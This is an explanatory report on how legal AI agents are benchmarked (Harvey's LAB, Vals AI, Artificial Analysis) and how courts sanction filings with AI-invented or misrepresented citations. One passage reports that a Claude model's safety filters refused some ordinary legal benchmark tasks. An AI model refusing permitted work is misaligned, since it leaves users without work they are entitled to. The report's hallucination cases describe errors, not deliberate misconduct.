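Most legal assignments involve much more than reading one disputed clause. A memo on a company acquisition may depend on dozens of findings, and one mistake can make the advice wrong. In November 2026, the best system on a demanding test of such work met 96% of the graders' requirements but met all of them on only 27% of the tasks.

### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

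Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas, with more than 75,000 grading criteria, or about 60 per task. Each task gives an AI agent a folder of documents and a request of about 50 words, written the way a partner might brief a junior lawyer. The folder holds the documents the agent needs, mixed with others it doesn't, so the test mostly measures how well a system reads and uses a client's files and doesn't measure how well it finds case law.

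In one task, a buyer plans to acquire a fictional software company for $458 million. The agent has to find the clauses in the company's contracts that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risk to the deal and write a memo for the board. The 57 grading criteria cover nine legal issues. A simple criterion requires the memo to note that a licence will stop being exclusive after the sale, and a harder one requires it to add up the financial exposure across all the contracts.

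Two LLM judges each mark every criterion as a pass or a fail. The final score is the all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which every criterion passed, averaged across the two judges. Grupen and colleagues argue that a memo covering eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the price or come to light after the deal closes.

### From 94% of criteria to 12% of tasks

Harvey keeps 120 tasks private so that developers can't train on them. In its report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that the model passed 94.1% of criteria but only 11.7% of tasks when Harvey tested it on this set. Harvey (2026) published the same 11.7% figure.

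Suppose every task had 60 criteria and the model had a 94.1% chance of meeting each one, regardless of how it did on the others. Its chance of meeting all of them would be:

$$0.941^{60} \approx 0.026$$

Claude Opus 5's pass rate was more than four times that 2.6%. One likely reason is that errors cluster. Each issue in the acquisition task has four to nine criteria, so a model that misreads one contract may get the facts, the severity rating and the recommendation wrong together. When the same number of errors falls on fewer tasks, more tasks have none.

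Differences in task length could also explain the gap, because a model is much more likely to pass a short task. If the held-out tasks had about 35 criteria each, independent errors alone would produce a pass rate of about 12%.

Anthropic ran Opus 5 on 1,235 of the public tasks. The model met 93.74% of the criteria but passed 23.58% of the tasks, since passing requires meeting every criterion. Each task had at least 23 criteria, and the median was 56. If errors were independent, the model would have passed at most 22.6% of the half with fewer criteria and 2.7% of the half with more, or about 12.6% overall. It passed almost twice that many, so its errors must have been concentrated in some of the tasks.

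Results on the two sets also show that the criterion rate is a poor predictor of the all-pass rate. Opus 5 met slightly fewer criteria on the public set than on the other, but passed twice the share of tasks. Anthropic used its own software, fewer tools and a single judge, so differences between the tasks may not explain the whole gap.

The failed tasks were mostly near misses. With 60 criteria per task, a 94.1% criterion pass rate means an average of 3.5 failures per task. Since 11.7% of the held-out tasks had none, the rest averaged about four. A lawyer who receives one of those memos doesn't know which points are wrong or missing.

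### The latest scores

Harvey's *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, completing 7.1% of tasks at a cost of about $51 each. Agents that checked and then revised their drafts scored 1.5 points higher on average, a large difference when the best score is 7.1%. Checking may not have caused the improvement, since better models may also be more likely to check their work.

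Two benchmarking companies now run the held-out tasks independently. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first on 19 November, passing 27.08% of tasks and 96.3% of criteria. Meta's Muse Ember ranked second, passing 25.00% of tasks. It cost 12 cents per task, compared with $10.55 for Gemini. With only 120 tasks, each score has a margin of error of several points, so we can't be sure that Gemini is better.

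The other company, Artificial Analysis, worked with Harvey to add a check for invented or false statements. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, a task scores zero if the output contains a "material" hallucination, one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. The table compares seven models that both companies tested.

| Model | Tasks passed, Vals AI | Tasks passed, Artificial Analysis | Criteria met, Artificial Analysis | Material hallucinations per task |
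|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder | 23.8% | 10.0% | 95.1% | 0.89 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 23.3% | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Qwen 4 Max | 21.3% | 9.4% | 91.2% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18.3% | 9.4% | 92.8% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.1% | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

Muse Wonder scores much higher than GPT-6.2 Astra at Vals but lower at Artificial Analysis. The hallucination check probably explains much of this. A judge working from a list of required points has no reason to deduct marks for a false statement that the list doesn't mention. Another Meta model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 96.0% of criteria at Artificial Analysis, more than any model in the table, but it averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task and passed only 8.9% of tasks. But the companies also use different judges and software, and Claude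 Fable 5.2 did slightly better at Artificial Analysis despite its many hallucinations.

Astra for Law 6.2, a version of OpenAI's model for legal work, had the highest score at Artificial Analysis, 20.8%. OpenAI advertised the result in *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) as it began letting its business customers request access.

Fable 5.2's low score at Vals is surprising for such a recent model. Refusals may be one cause, because Anthropic's safety filters block some requests. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) tested this for the previous version by having other Claude models take over when it refused. Counting those tasks as failures lowered its LAB score only from 6.67% to 5.83%, a difference of one task out of 120, so refusals explain little of that version's low score.

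### Why scores from different versions don't compare

The published LAB scores for Claude Fable come from four different set-ups, so the lower scores for the later version don't necessarily mean the model got worse. Harvey (2026) reported 13.3% for Fable 5 in June, and Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) reported 14.2% for the same model in July. By November, Fable 5.2 had 5.0% from one company and 7.2% from the other.

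In July, Artificial Analysis used a single Gemini judge and had no hallucination check. It now uses three judges from different developers. Vals has changed its software so that, for example, an agent can continue after filling its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once). Vals also used to count a criterion as met only if both judges passed it, but it now averages the judges' pass rates, which makes the criterion score look higher.

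Harvey also removed 17 impossible criteria from the held-out set. At 60 criteria per task, these were about 0.2% of the total. But if each was in a different task, 17 of the 120 tasks would have been impossible to pass without this change, and even a perfect system would have scored 86%.

Judges' mistakes have the same effect. Suppose a memo meets all 60 criteria and a judge marks each one correctly 99% of the time. The judge will pass the memo only 55% of the time (0.99^60). For a task with 194 criteria, the most in the public set, this falls to 14%. Averaging two such judges makes the score steadier but no higher, because both tend to fail good work. A lenient judge causes the opposite problem by passing memos that contain errors.

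Small technical faults also affect scores. Vals found that the judges couldn't see tracked changes in Word documents, even though some tasks required them. Anthropic estimates that fixing this and recovering outputs that had been cut off raised all-pass scores by 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

Harvey now competes on its own test, LAB. It trained a model called Tenet on about 1,750 tasks with the same structure as LAB's, graded by an LLM judge. Tenet passed almost twice as many held-out tasks as Kimi K3, the open model it was built from. It also improved on two agent tests from other companies, which suggests that it didn't just learn to satisfy Harvey's rubrics. Still, scores from outside companies are more convincing, because Harvey wrote the test, trained on similar tasks and sells the results of that work to law firms.

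### Four AI products and a group of lawyers

Unlike the LAB results above, Vals AI's *VLAIR* study of legal research, published in October 2025, compared AI systems with lawyers. Six large US law firms helped write 200 questions and model answers. Vals put the questions to ChatGPT and three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage). Lawyers from one US firm had two weeks to answer the same questions and could use any tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

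The graders gave up to three points for accuracy, three for authoritativeness (how well the cited sources supported the answer) and two for appropriateness (whether a lawyer could send the answer to a client unedited). These criteria counted for 50%, 40% and 10% of the final score. The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the legal products (80%), but the legal products averaged six percentage points higher for authoritativeness.

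Under this weighting, the answer that gave the tenant the wrong deposit deadline could get zero for accuracy and still score 50%, because it cited the right sources and was easy to read. An answer with errors serious enough to cast doubt on all of it would still get one point for accuracy if its conclusion was right. With full marks for everything else, it would score about 67%, almost as high as the lawyers' average.

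The lawyers lost some points for being brief. Asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations, they gave the general rule but not the exceptions in the model answer and scored 18%, while the AI products scored 80–100%. On another question, about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed "broker" in California, the lawyers recognised that the words referred to securities and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, in some cases because they took the question to be about real estate. The lawyers also had fewer zero scores than the AI products.

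Vals reports that the AI products did better than the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers did better, their average lead was 9 points. Those margins imply an overall lead of about 21 points for the AI products, but the gap in the overall scores was 5 to 9 points. Vals may have calculated the margins on a different basis, so the overall scores are safer to quote.

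The largest vendors, Thomson Reuters, vLex, Harvey and LexisNexis, were missing from the legal research study. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the first three had taken part in a February 2025 study of other legal tasks, while LexisNexis had withdrawn from it. Vals lets vendors withdraw before publication, which could remove weak results and make AI products look better than they are. At least one vendor in the research study was also a Vals customer. Vals collected the answers in July 2025, so the results describe products that are now well over a year old.

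### Legal Research Bench and LegalBench

Vals AI has since built *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test with all-pass grading in which agents can search case law and the web to answer questions written by practising lawyers. On 5 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.77%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, which tied at 55.29%. The percentages imply a test of 208 questions, so the leader was ahead by one question. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.42%.

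These scores are far higher than those on LAB, but the rubrics are much shorter, averaging 9.35 items. Claude Opus 5 met 94.1% of rubric items on LAB's held-out tasks. If a model had that chance of meeting each item here, it would meet every item on a rubric of average length about 57% of the time. Opus 5 actually scored 55.29%. The close match is partly luck, since the two tests cover different work, but it shows that shorter rubrics could account for most of the difference between 12% and 55%.

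Models had the most trouble on questions that required reconciling several authorities, such as conflicting decisions or the laws of different states. Across all models tested, the all-pass rate was 20.7% on these questions and 28.4% overall. Questions about whether a rule was still good law were barely harder than average, at 27.3%. Models did much worse on the German and Chinese tests of old and new law, which targeted cases where the date decided the answer.

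LegalBench, an older collection built largely by academics, has 162 tasks, most with short answers. It tests separate skills, such as classifying a trademark, so even a high score wouldn't show that a system could write a reliable memo. Its standard grader often requires an exact match with the expected answer. If that answer is "fanciful", a model that replies "the mark is fanciful" is scored as wrong. Harvey avoided this in its own tests by making the model answer in a fixed format. Models that are equally capable at legal tasks can therefore get different LegalBench scores because testers handle formatting differently.

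### Whether all-pass is too strict

Vals defends all-pass grading by arguing that a partly correct answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one, because it may seem sound while leaving out something critical. That is a good reason not to rely on averages, but it applies only to criteria that matter. LAB's criteria include formatting choices as well as deadlines and dollar amounts, so a memo fails for one formatting fault just as it would for missing a clause that could stop the deal.

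Good lawyers might fail many of these tasks too. If a lawyer had a 98% chance of meeting each of 60 criteria, and errors were independent, the lawyer would meet all 60 only 30% of the time, about the same as Gemini 4 Argon. The lawyers in the 2025 study lost points for leaving things out, which suggests that some would do badly against a list of 60 points they hadn't seen. Without lawyers' scores on LAB, we can't tell how much of the best model's 73% failure rate is due to bad work rather than an exacting test.

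One improvement would be to require answers to meet every essential criterion and give partial credit for the rest. Legal Research Bench partly does this, because its experts include only points that a correct answer must contain. Artificial Analysis also reports how often a model misses no more than one or two criteria, which helps separate near misses from bad failures, though even a single missed criterion could be the important one.

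Lawyers could also compare whole outputs instead of scoring each one against a rubric. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers did both with outputs that the researchers had deliberately made better or worse. Direct comparisons identified the better output more reliably than rubric scores (0.669 against 0.542 on the paper's measure) and took less than half the time. But a comparison only shows which output is better, and both could contain an error that would harm the client.

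Thomson Reuters, which sells CoCounsel, prefers to have attorneys judge whether the work is usable. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) reports that attorneys rated CoCounsel's output above an expert's reference answer on nearly 40% of 50 tasks. Each task would have taken a lawyer about six hours, and CoCounsel took less than eight minutes. Alexander is a vice president at Thomson Reuters, which also wrote the tasks. The result suggests that a lawyer's answer isn't always the best one available, but it doesn't show how many of the other outputs had serious errors.

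A human baseline helps show whether a test is realistic, but beating it doesn't make a system safe to rely on. The lawyers' score depends on which lawyers take part, how long they have and whether they know the field. The lawyers in the Vals study couldn't ask a client what a question meant, which they would normally do. An average score also doesn't show what kinds of errors were made. A brief answer that omits an exception and a confident answer based on the wrong area of law might get similar scores, but a client or colleague is more likely to notice that the brief answer needs more detail than that the confident one is wrong.

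Most firms will have a lawyer review the output, so the more useful comparison is between a lawyer working alone and a lawyer checking a system's draft. The Vals study didn't test that, and the LAB scores don't measure it. If a draft has four faults among 60 points, the time it saves depends on how quickly the lawyer can find the faults.

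## What courts require of people who file or decide with AI help

A lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for what it says about the law, even if a model wrote the draft. Since 2023, courts have had to spell out what that responsibility involves. Their new rules and penalties deal most clearly with citations to authorities that don't exist. They are less clear about real authorities that don't support the claim they are cited for, and they hardly address filings that identify the right law but apply it incorrectly.

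### Mata v. Avianca

The first widely known case began as an injury claim against the airline Avianca. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT to research their opposition to a motion to dismiss because their firm's subscription gave them little access to federal cases. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that their filing cited at least six decisions that no court had made. When the other side and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

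In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered the lawyers to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found they had acted in bad faith, largely because of what they did after the problem came to light.

Castel attached one of the fake opinions, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co.", to his ruling as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis both initially imported the fake opinion's text, with links to the other invented cases it cited. Within days, they replaced the text with an unsearchable image. Both services now put a warning on decisions that discuss fake citations. Without such precautions, a research tool that searches court opinions could retrieve an invented case from a ruling that discusses it.

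### Who files bad citations, and what is wrong with them

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, keeps the database that most people use to follow these cases. An entry is normally a decision in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Many of these decisions contain only a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions, and it leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

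*Commit or Abstain?* reports that 933 of the 2,203 cases listed on 19 October (42%) involved a real authority cited for something it doesn't support. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) ranks fabrication as the most common error type. In 50 consecutive entries from 4 to 17 November 2025, Charlotin recorded fabricated material in 39, misrepresented material in 21, and both in 16. Only two involved repealed law.

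People without a lawyer account for most of the US cases. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries on 12 October, of which 885 involved unrepresented litigants and 587 involved lawyers. The pattern is similar in the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), which covers 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents. Unrepresented litigants make up 64% of its entries and lawyers 18%, with the rest mixed or unclear.

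Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 cases involving US lawyers up to October 2025. It found that 90% of the firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer, and about half were solo practices. The figures don't include how many filings each kind of firm makes, so they don't show that small firms are more careless. Large firms make these mistakes too. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* reports that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms in New York, apologized to a federal judge for a filing with AI-invented citations.

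### Duties that existed before AI

Castel relied on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under this rule, anyone who signs a filing in a federal trial court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments are warranted by existing law or by a nonfrivolous argument for changing it. Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Hicks (2026) quotes this line in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

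In principle, Rule 11 covers citing a repealed statute as well as an invented case, since neither is existing law. But it allows a mistaken reading or a weak application as long as the argument isn't frivolous, because lawyers couldn't argue for a new reading of a statute if courts punished every argument that failed.

The rule also applies to legal arguments, not to citations themselves. A lawyer who cited a case that a model invented to support a sound legal principle could reply that existing law still warranted the argument.

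The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' ethical duties to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, since each state sets its own binding rules. It requires lawyers to check a model's output, but how much checking is appropriate "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", according to a passage that Vaquill quotes. This is sensible, but it leaves lawyers to judge how reliable a tool is, and many have no good way to do so.

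The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3 requires a lawyer to tell the court about binding authority that directly contradicts the client's position if the other side hasn't mentioned it. Few other duties cover what a filing leaves out. The rule also forbids false statements of law, but only if the lawyer knows they are false, and a lawyer who trusted a chatbot usually didn't know.

### United States v. Farris

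The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows how courts deal with filings that misrepresent real cases. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug crimes, and the trial court raised his offence level for sentencing because it found that he had played a leadership role. Steven Howe, his court-appointed lawyer, appealed. The appeal judges became suspicious when they saw the file name of Howe's brief, "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is Westlaw's AI tool.

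The brief quoted the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines and two earlier Sixth Circuit cases. All three sources exist, but none contains the words quoted. The brief also said that the court had reversed a similar increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court had rejected an increase, but only because of how the trial court had counted the participants. The defendant had conceded that he was a leader.

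Howe admitted that a staff member had uploaded documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft. He then worked on the draft for six hours without properly checking it, which he also admitted. The court acknowledged his candour and his 40-year career without discipline, but it removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible disciplinary proceedings. Farris has to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

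The judges wrote that lawyers must verify "the citations and propositions" they submit, whatever tools they use, and that citing real authorities "does not absolve" Howe. A database search would have found all three of his sources, and a text search would have exposed the false quotations, but someone had to read *Washington* to discover that it was decided the other way.

The court added that buying a tool from a trusted legal publisher is no defence either. *Commit or Abstain?* reports a later case, in October 2026, in which another federal court dealt with a filer who admitted relying on one of Westlaw's AI tools for statements of law without checking them.

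Courts differ more on punishment than on the duty to verify AI-generated work. The law firm Kegler Brown compares *Farris* with *Dec v. Mullin*, which the Seventh Circuit decided four days earlier. Both courts held that lawyers have this duty, but they disagreed about how harshly to treat those who neglect it.

### Florida's rule and the alternatives

Some courts have required people to disclose whether they used AI and to certify that they checked the result. Several of Florida's judicial circuits had their own versions of this requirement until May 2026, when the Supreme Court of Florida replaced them with a single rule. Under *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), case number SC2026-0673, a person who signs a filing now also states that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited."

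The rule took effect on 15 June and applies to both lawyers and people representing themselves. Judges can punish a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after giving the signer a chance to be heard. In a separate order, the court barred local courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements.

Signers state that there are good grounds for the document, but only "to the best of" their knowledge. The new sentence has no such qualification, so a signer who sincerely believed a fake case was real has still made a false statement. It also applies to the authorities themselves, which closes the gap in Rule 11 for an invented case that supports a sound rule.

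The rule's scope depends on what "accurately cited" means. It could mean only that the name, volume and page are right or, more broadly, that the case also supports the sentence it follows. In its explanation, the court mentions "fabricated" authorities but not misrepresented ones. The conduct in *Farris* would breach the rule only on the broader reading, unless a false quotation counts as an inaccurate citation even on the narrow one.

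Florida's rule applies whether or not anyone used AI, which helps because courts often can't find out. In *State v. Smith*, which the Nebraska Supreme Court decided on 4 December 2026, a lawyer admitted that two cases in a brief didn't exist but said that no generative AI had written that part. Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reports that the court never determined where the cases came from. The court didn't need to know, because lawyers must verify authorities whether or not they use AI. It struck the cases and the arguments that relied on them from the brief and referred the lawyer for discipline. Under a rule that required only disclosure of AI use, the court would first have had to determine whether AI was used.

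Other states are considering different wording. *Commit or Abstain?* describes a Texas proposal from June 2026 that would have signers state that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Unlike Florida's rule, the proposal mentions quotations and holdings, but a lawyer could argue that a misread holding isn't a fabricated one. The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that authorities exist and are accurate. According to Vaquill, the Fifth Circuit considered but did not adopt a certification rule for all filers.

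The table compares these requirements with the five parts of a correct legal answer. The entries are interpretations of the text, and courts have not yet settled several of them.

| Requirement | Source exists | Supports the proposition | In force and binding | Read correctly | Applied correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unless arguable | Unless arguable |
| Duty stated in *Farris* | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably | No |
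| Florida's new sentence | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Texas proposal | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |

Suppose a lawyer sued the landlord in the deposit example after counting the 30 days from the wrong date. The complaint accurately cites a real statute and a real case. The lawyer could truthfully make the statement that Florida requires, but the claim would fail because the landlord still had two weeks to pay.

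### Corrections that leave the error in place

A lawyer can remove a fake citation without removing the false statement of law. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a fee dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the defendants complained in January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, admitted using an AI tool and filed a corrected brief the next day. Brinsa explains in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the new version dropped the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

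Rollo, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, had asked a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the brief's citations, then filed it without checking it himself. His clients won the underlying dispute, but the judge ordered him to pay $2,500. She did not sanction the firm, which had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. She also did not order Rollo to take a course on AI ethics, because he had already completed several.

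In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal court in Oregon was harsher about a similar correction. The lawyers had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases were cited to support, and the court called this a cover-up. By Vaquill's count, the $110,204.38 in that case is the largest amount in the database for a US case involving a lawyer.

The penalty for an error depends partly on how the lawyer responds once it is found. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit (2026) ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for filing an unverified AI-written brief and then not being forthcoming about it. The court said a more candid response would probably have led to a lighter sanction. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers for six months and told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and disclose the source of the error. Feldman (2026),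 in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent cases and found that the seriousness of the error sets a baseline for the penalty, while delay, concealment and blaming others often determine how severe it becomes.

The number of errors matters too. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations* reports that in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the court found more than two dozen fake citations, as well as real ones that didn't support the points they were cited for. The two lawyers had to pay more than $100,000, according to Dinsmore & Shohl's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six Figure Sanctions*.

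Sometimes neither side can be relied on to catch the other's mistakes. Amir (2026) reported in June, in *'This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario'*, that a judge had removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides were using AI to argue it.

### England and Wales

The leading English judgment is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), in which the High Court dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister cited five nonexistent cases in a homeless man's claim against a council. In the other, a solicitor relied on the client's research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited didn't exist. Some of the others didn't contain the words quoted from them or support the point they were cited for.

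The court held that lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports or the National Archives' database of judgments. Possible penalties range from a public admonition to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in 2026 in which undisclosed AI use or other trouble with AI tools had affected proceedings. One involved a senior crown prosecutor who cited an invented case to the High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian, which understood that the invented case had come from an AI answer to an internet search. A person can therefore rely on a model's legal research without opening a chatbot.

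### AI in evidence

Rules about citations don't cover the facts of a case, which AI can also distort. Bot Mutiny describes an English case in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother. He asked it for "the most tear-jerking" victim personal statement, a document that tells the judge how a crime has affected someone. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, but it refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence.

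Expert witnesses have misused AI too. A regional court in Darmstadt, Germany, cut an expert's fee to nothing in November 2025 over fabricated material, according to Charlotin.

In the United States, federal rulemakers published a proposed Rule of Evidence 707 in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It would apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert to explain it. The output would have to pass the same test as expert testimony, which requires sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied to the case. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. Under the federal rulemaking process, the proposal can't take effect before December 2027.

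Rule 707 would require a judge to look at how a system reached its result, which no citation rule does. But it would cover only evidence, so a model's conclusion about what a statute means would still reach the judge as ordinary legal argument.

### Errors in judges' own decisions

Judges have made the same mistakes with AI as lawyers. In July 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. Neals's opinion attributed quotations to real cases that didn't contain them. After Senator Chuck Grassley questioned them, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) mentions Grassley's criticism.

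In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, Langham (2026) counts four US entries involving judges in 2025 and four more by late July 2026. Charlotin records that Colombia's Supreme Court quashed a judge's order in November 2025 because it contained two false quotations.

A judge's error is more dangerous than a lawyer's because no opposing side checks a ruling before it is issued. The losing party can appeal, but that takes time and money, and the ruling stands in the meantime. Later courts may also cite it.

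Most controls on judges' use of AI are guidance. The guidance for judges in England and Wales says they are personally responsible for everything produced in their name and advises against using AI to find new law that they can't verify. California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address invented output. Neither imposes a penalty comparable to those lawyers face.

The EU's AI Act regulates the AI systems themselves. Its high-risk category covers systems that help courts interpret and apply the law, and systems used in a similar way in arbitration and other alternatives to court. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as 2 December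 2027.

Of these instruments, the AI Act comes closest to covering correct application of the law, because it lists that task separately, but it sets no accuracy figure. It also leaves out tools that only lawyers use, so the same research product could be high-risk when a vendor sells it to a court but not to a law firm.

### Whether sanctions and certificates deter

Penalties didn't stop the growth in errors during the first three years. Vaquill counted 4 US entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. AI use was also growing quickly, so the rate of errors per filing may have risen much less, and the growth might have been worse without sanctions. Liu and colleagues note that one federal court concluded that earlier, milder penalties had not been enough to deter lawyers.

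The number of cases per quarter has recently started to fall. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth as of late November. The last figure will rise as the quarter ends and Charlotin finds more decisions. But growth in the overall count also slowed, from about five cases a day between mid-May and 10 October to three or four a day after that.

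Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools. If that is right, the fall is little evidence of deterrence. Courts may also be writing less about a problem that no longer surprises them. Better models may also invent fewer cases but still misrepresent real ones, and those errors are harder for a court to notice and so less likely to appear in the count.

Most people whom a court catches pay nothing. Penalties have also become less common, although Langham reads the figures as a sign that judges' patience has run out. Courts imposed a monetary sanction in 97 of the 524 US cases from 2025 (19%) and in 58 of the 668 from 2026 up to late July (9%). Referrals for discipline fell from 11% to 3%. Some of the 2026 cases will still lead to fines, so the real drop is probably smaller. When a case involving a lawyer leads to a payment, the median is $3,000 by Vaquill's count.

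The largest sanctions are usually orders to repay the other side's legal costs. Bloomberg Government reports that an Illinois firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. Such orders may deter better than fines because they give opponents a reason to check citations. They don't help against litigants with no money, who file most of the bad ones.

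Courts can also sanction some signers of a document and not others. In a Delaware federal case, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third was a local lawyer who had received the filing at the last minute.

A more basic weakness of certificates is that a person can sign one without checking anything. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers to certify that they understand AI's unreliability and then file a flawed brief anyway. The example of Rollo, who trained colleagues on AI, shows that knowing the risk isn't enough. A certificate may help unrepresented people more, because many of them don't know that a chatbot can invent a case. They would still need somewhere to look the case up and someone to tell them whether it helps them.

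### Why courts mostly catch invented cases

A clerk can show in minutes that a case can't be found, and nobody can defend citing one that was never decided. Misrepresentation of a real case takes longer to prove and is easier to dispute. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* points out that lawyers stretched the meaning of cases long before AI. If courts punished every strained reading, they would spend much of their time on arguments about sanctions.

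Courts act on clear misrepresentation when they find it. In November 2025, a New York court publicly censured a lawyer for misrepresenting three cases. Charlotin's entry records no fabricated cases in that matter. But finding misrepresentation can depend on luck or on the opposing party. In *Farris*, the judges first noticed a file name. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court investigated after Fivehouse pointed out fabricated quotations and misstated holdings in a government lawyer's response.

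The ordinary safeguard against errors in applying a rule is the lawsuit. The other side argues that the rule doesn't fit the facts, and the judge decides. This works reasonably well when both sides have competent lawyers. It doesn't protect people or companies who never go to court, such as a company that signs a contract because of a bad memo or a tenant who gives up a good claim because a chatbot miscounted the days.

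## What a firm can test before it relies on a system

No opponent or judge checks a firm's advice before it reaches the client, so the firm has to find the mistakes itself. How closely its lawyers need to check depends on how often the system fails at that kind of work. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 allows less checking when earlier tests give a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of New York's court rules and bar guidance, quotes that passage and finds that these documents repeatedly call for error rates that nobody has measured. Public benchmarks can help a firm shortlist systems, but it needs tests on its own work to estimate its own error rate.

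### Choose one task and rank its errors

A firm should test a system on a specific task, such as telling tenants when their deposit is due, rather than on something as broad as "legal research". Williams describes a lawyer who trusts a tool because it has summarised short documents well, then uses it to draft arguments from many long ones. Its success with short summaries is weak evidence that it can draft those arguments well.

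Before running the system, lawyers should list what could go wrong. Williams takes three measures from risk analysis: how often an error happens, how much harm it does, and how likely someone is to catch it in time. The test will measure the first, but lawyers can estimate the other two in advance. For deposit questions, the list might begin like this:

| Error | Harm | How a reviewer could find it |
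|---|---|---|
| Wrong deadline | Serious: the client sues too early or gives up a good claim | Redo the calculation |
| Exception left out | Serious: the advice may be the opposite of the law | Redo the research |
| Real case that doesn't support the rule | Serious if the advice depends on it | Open the case |
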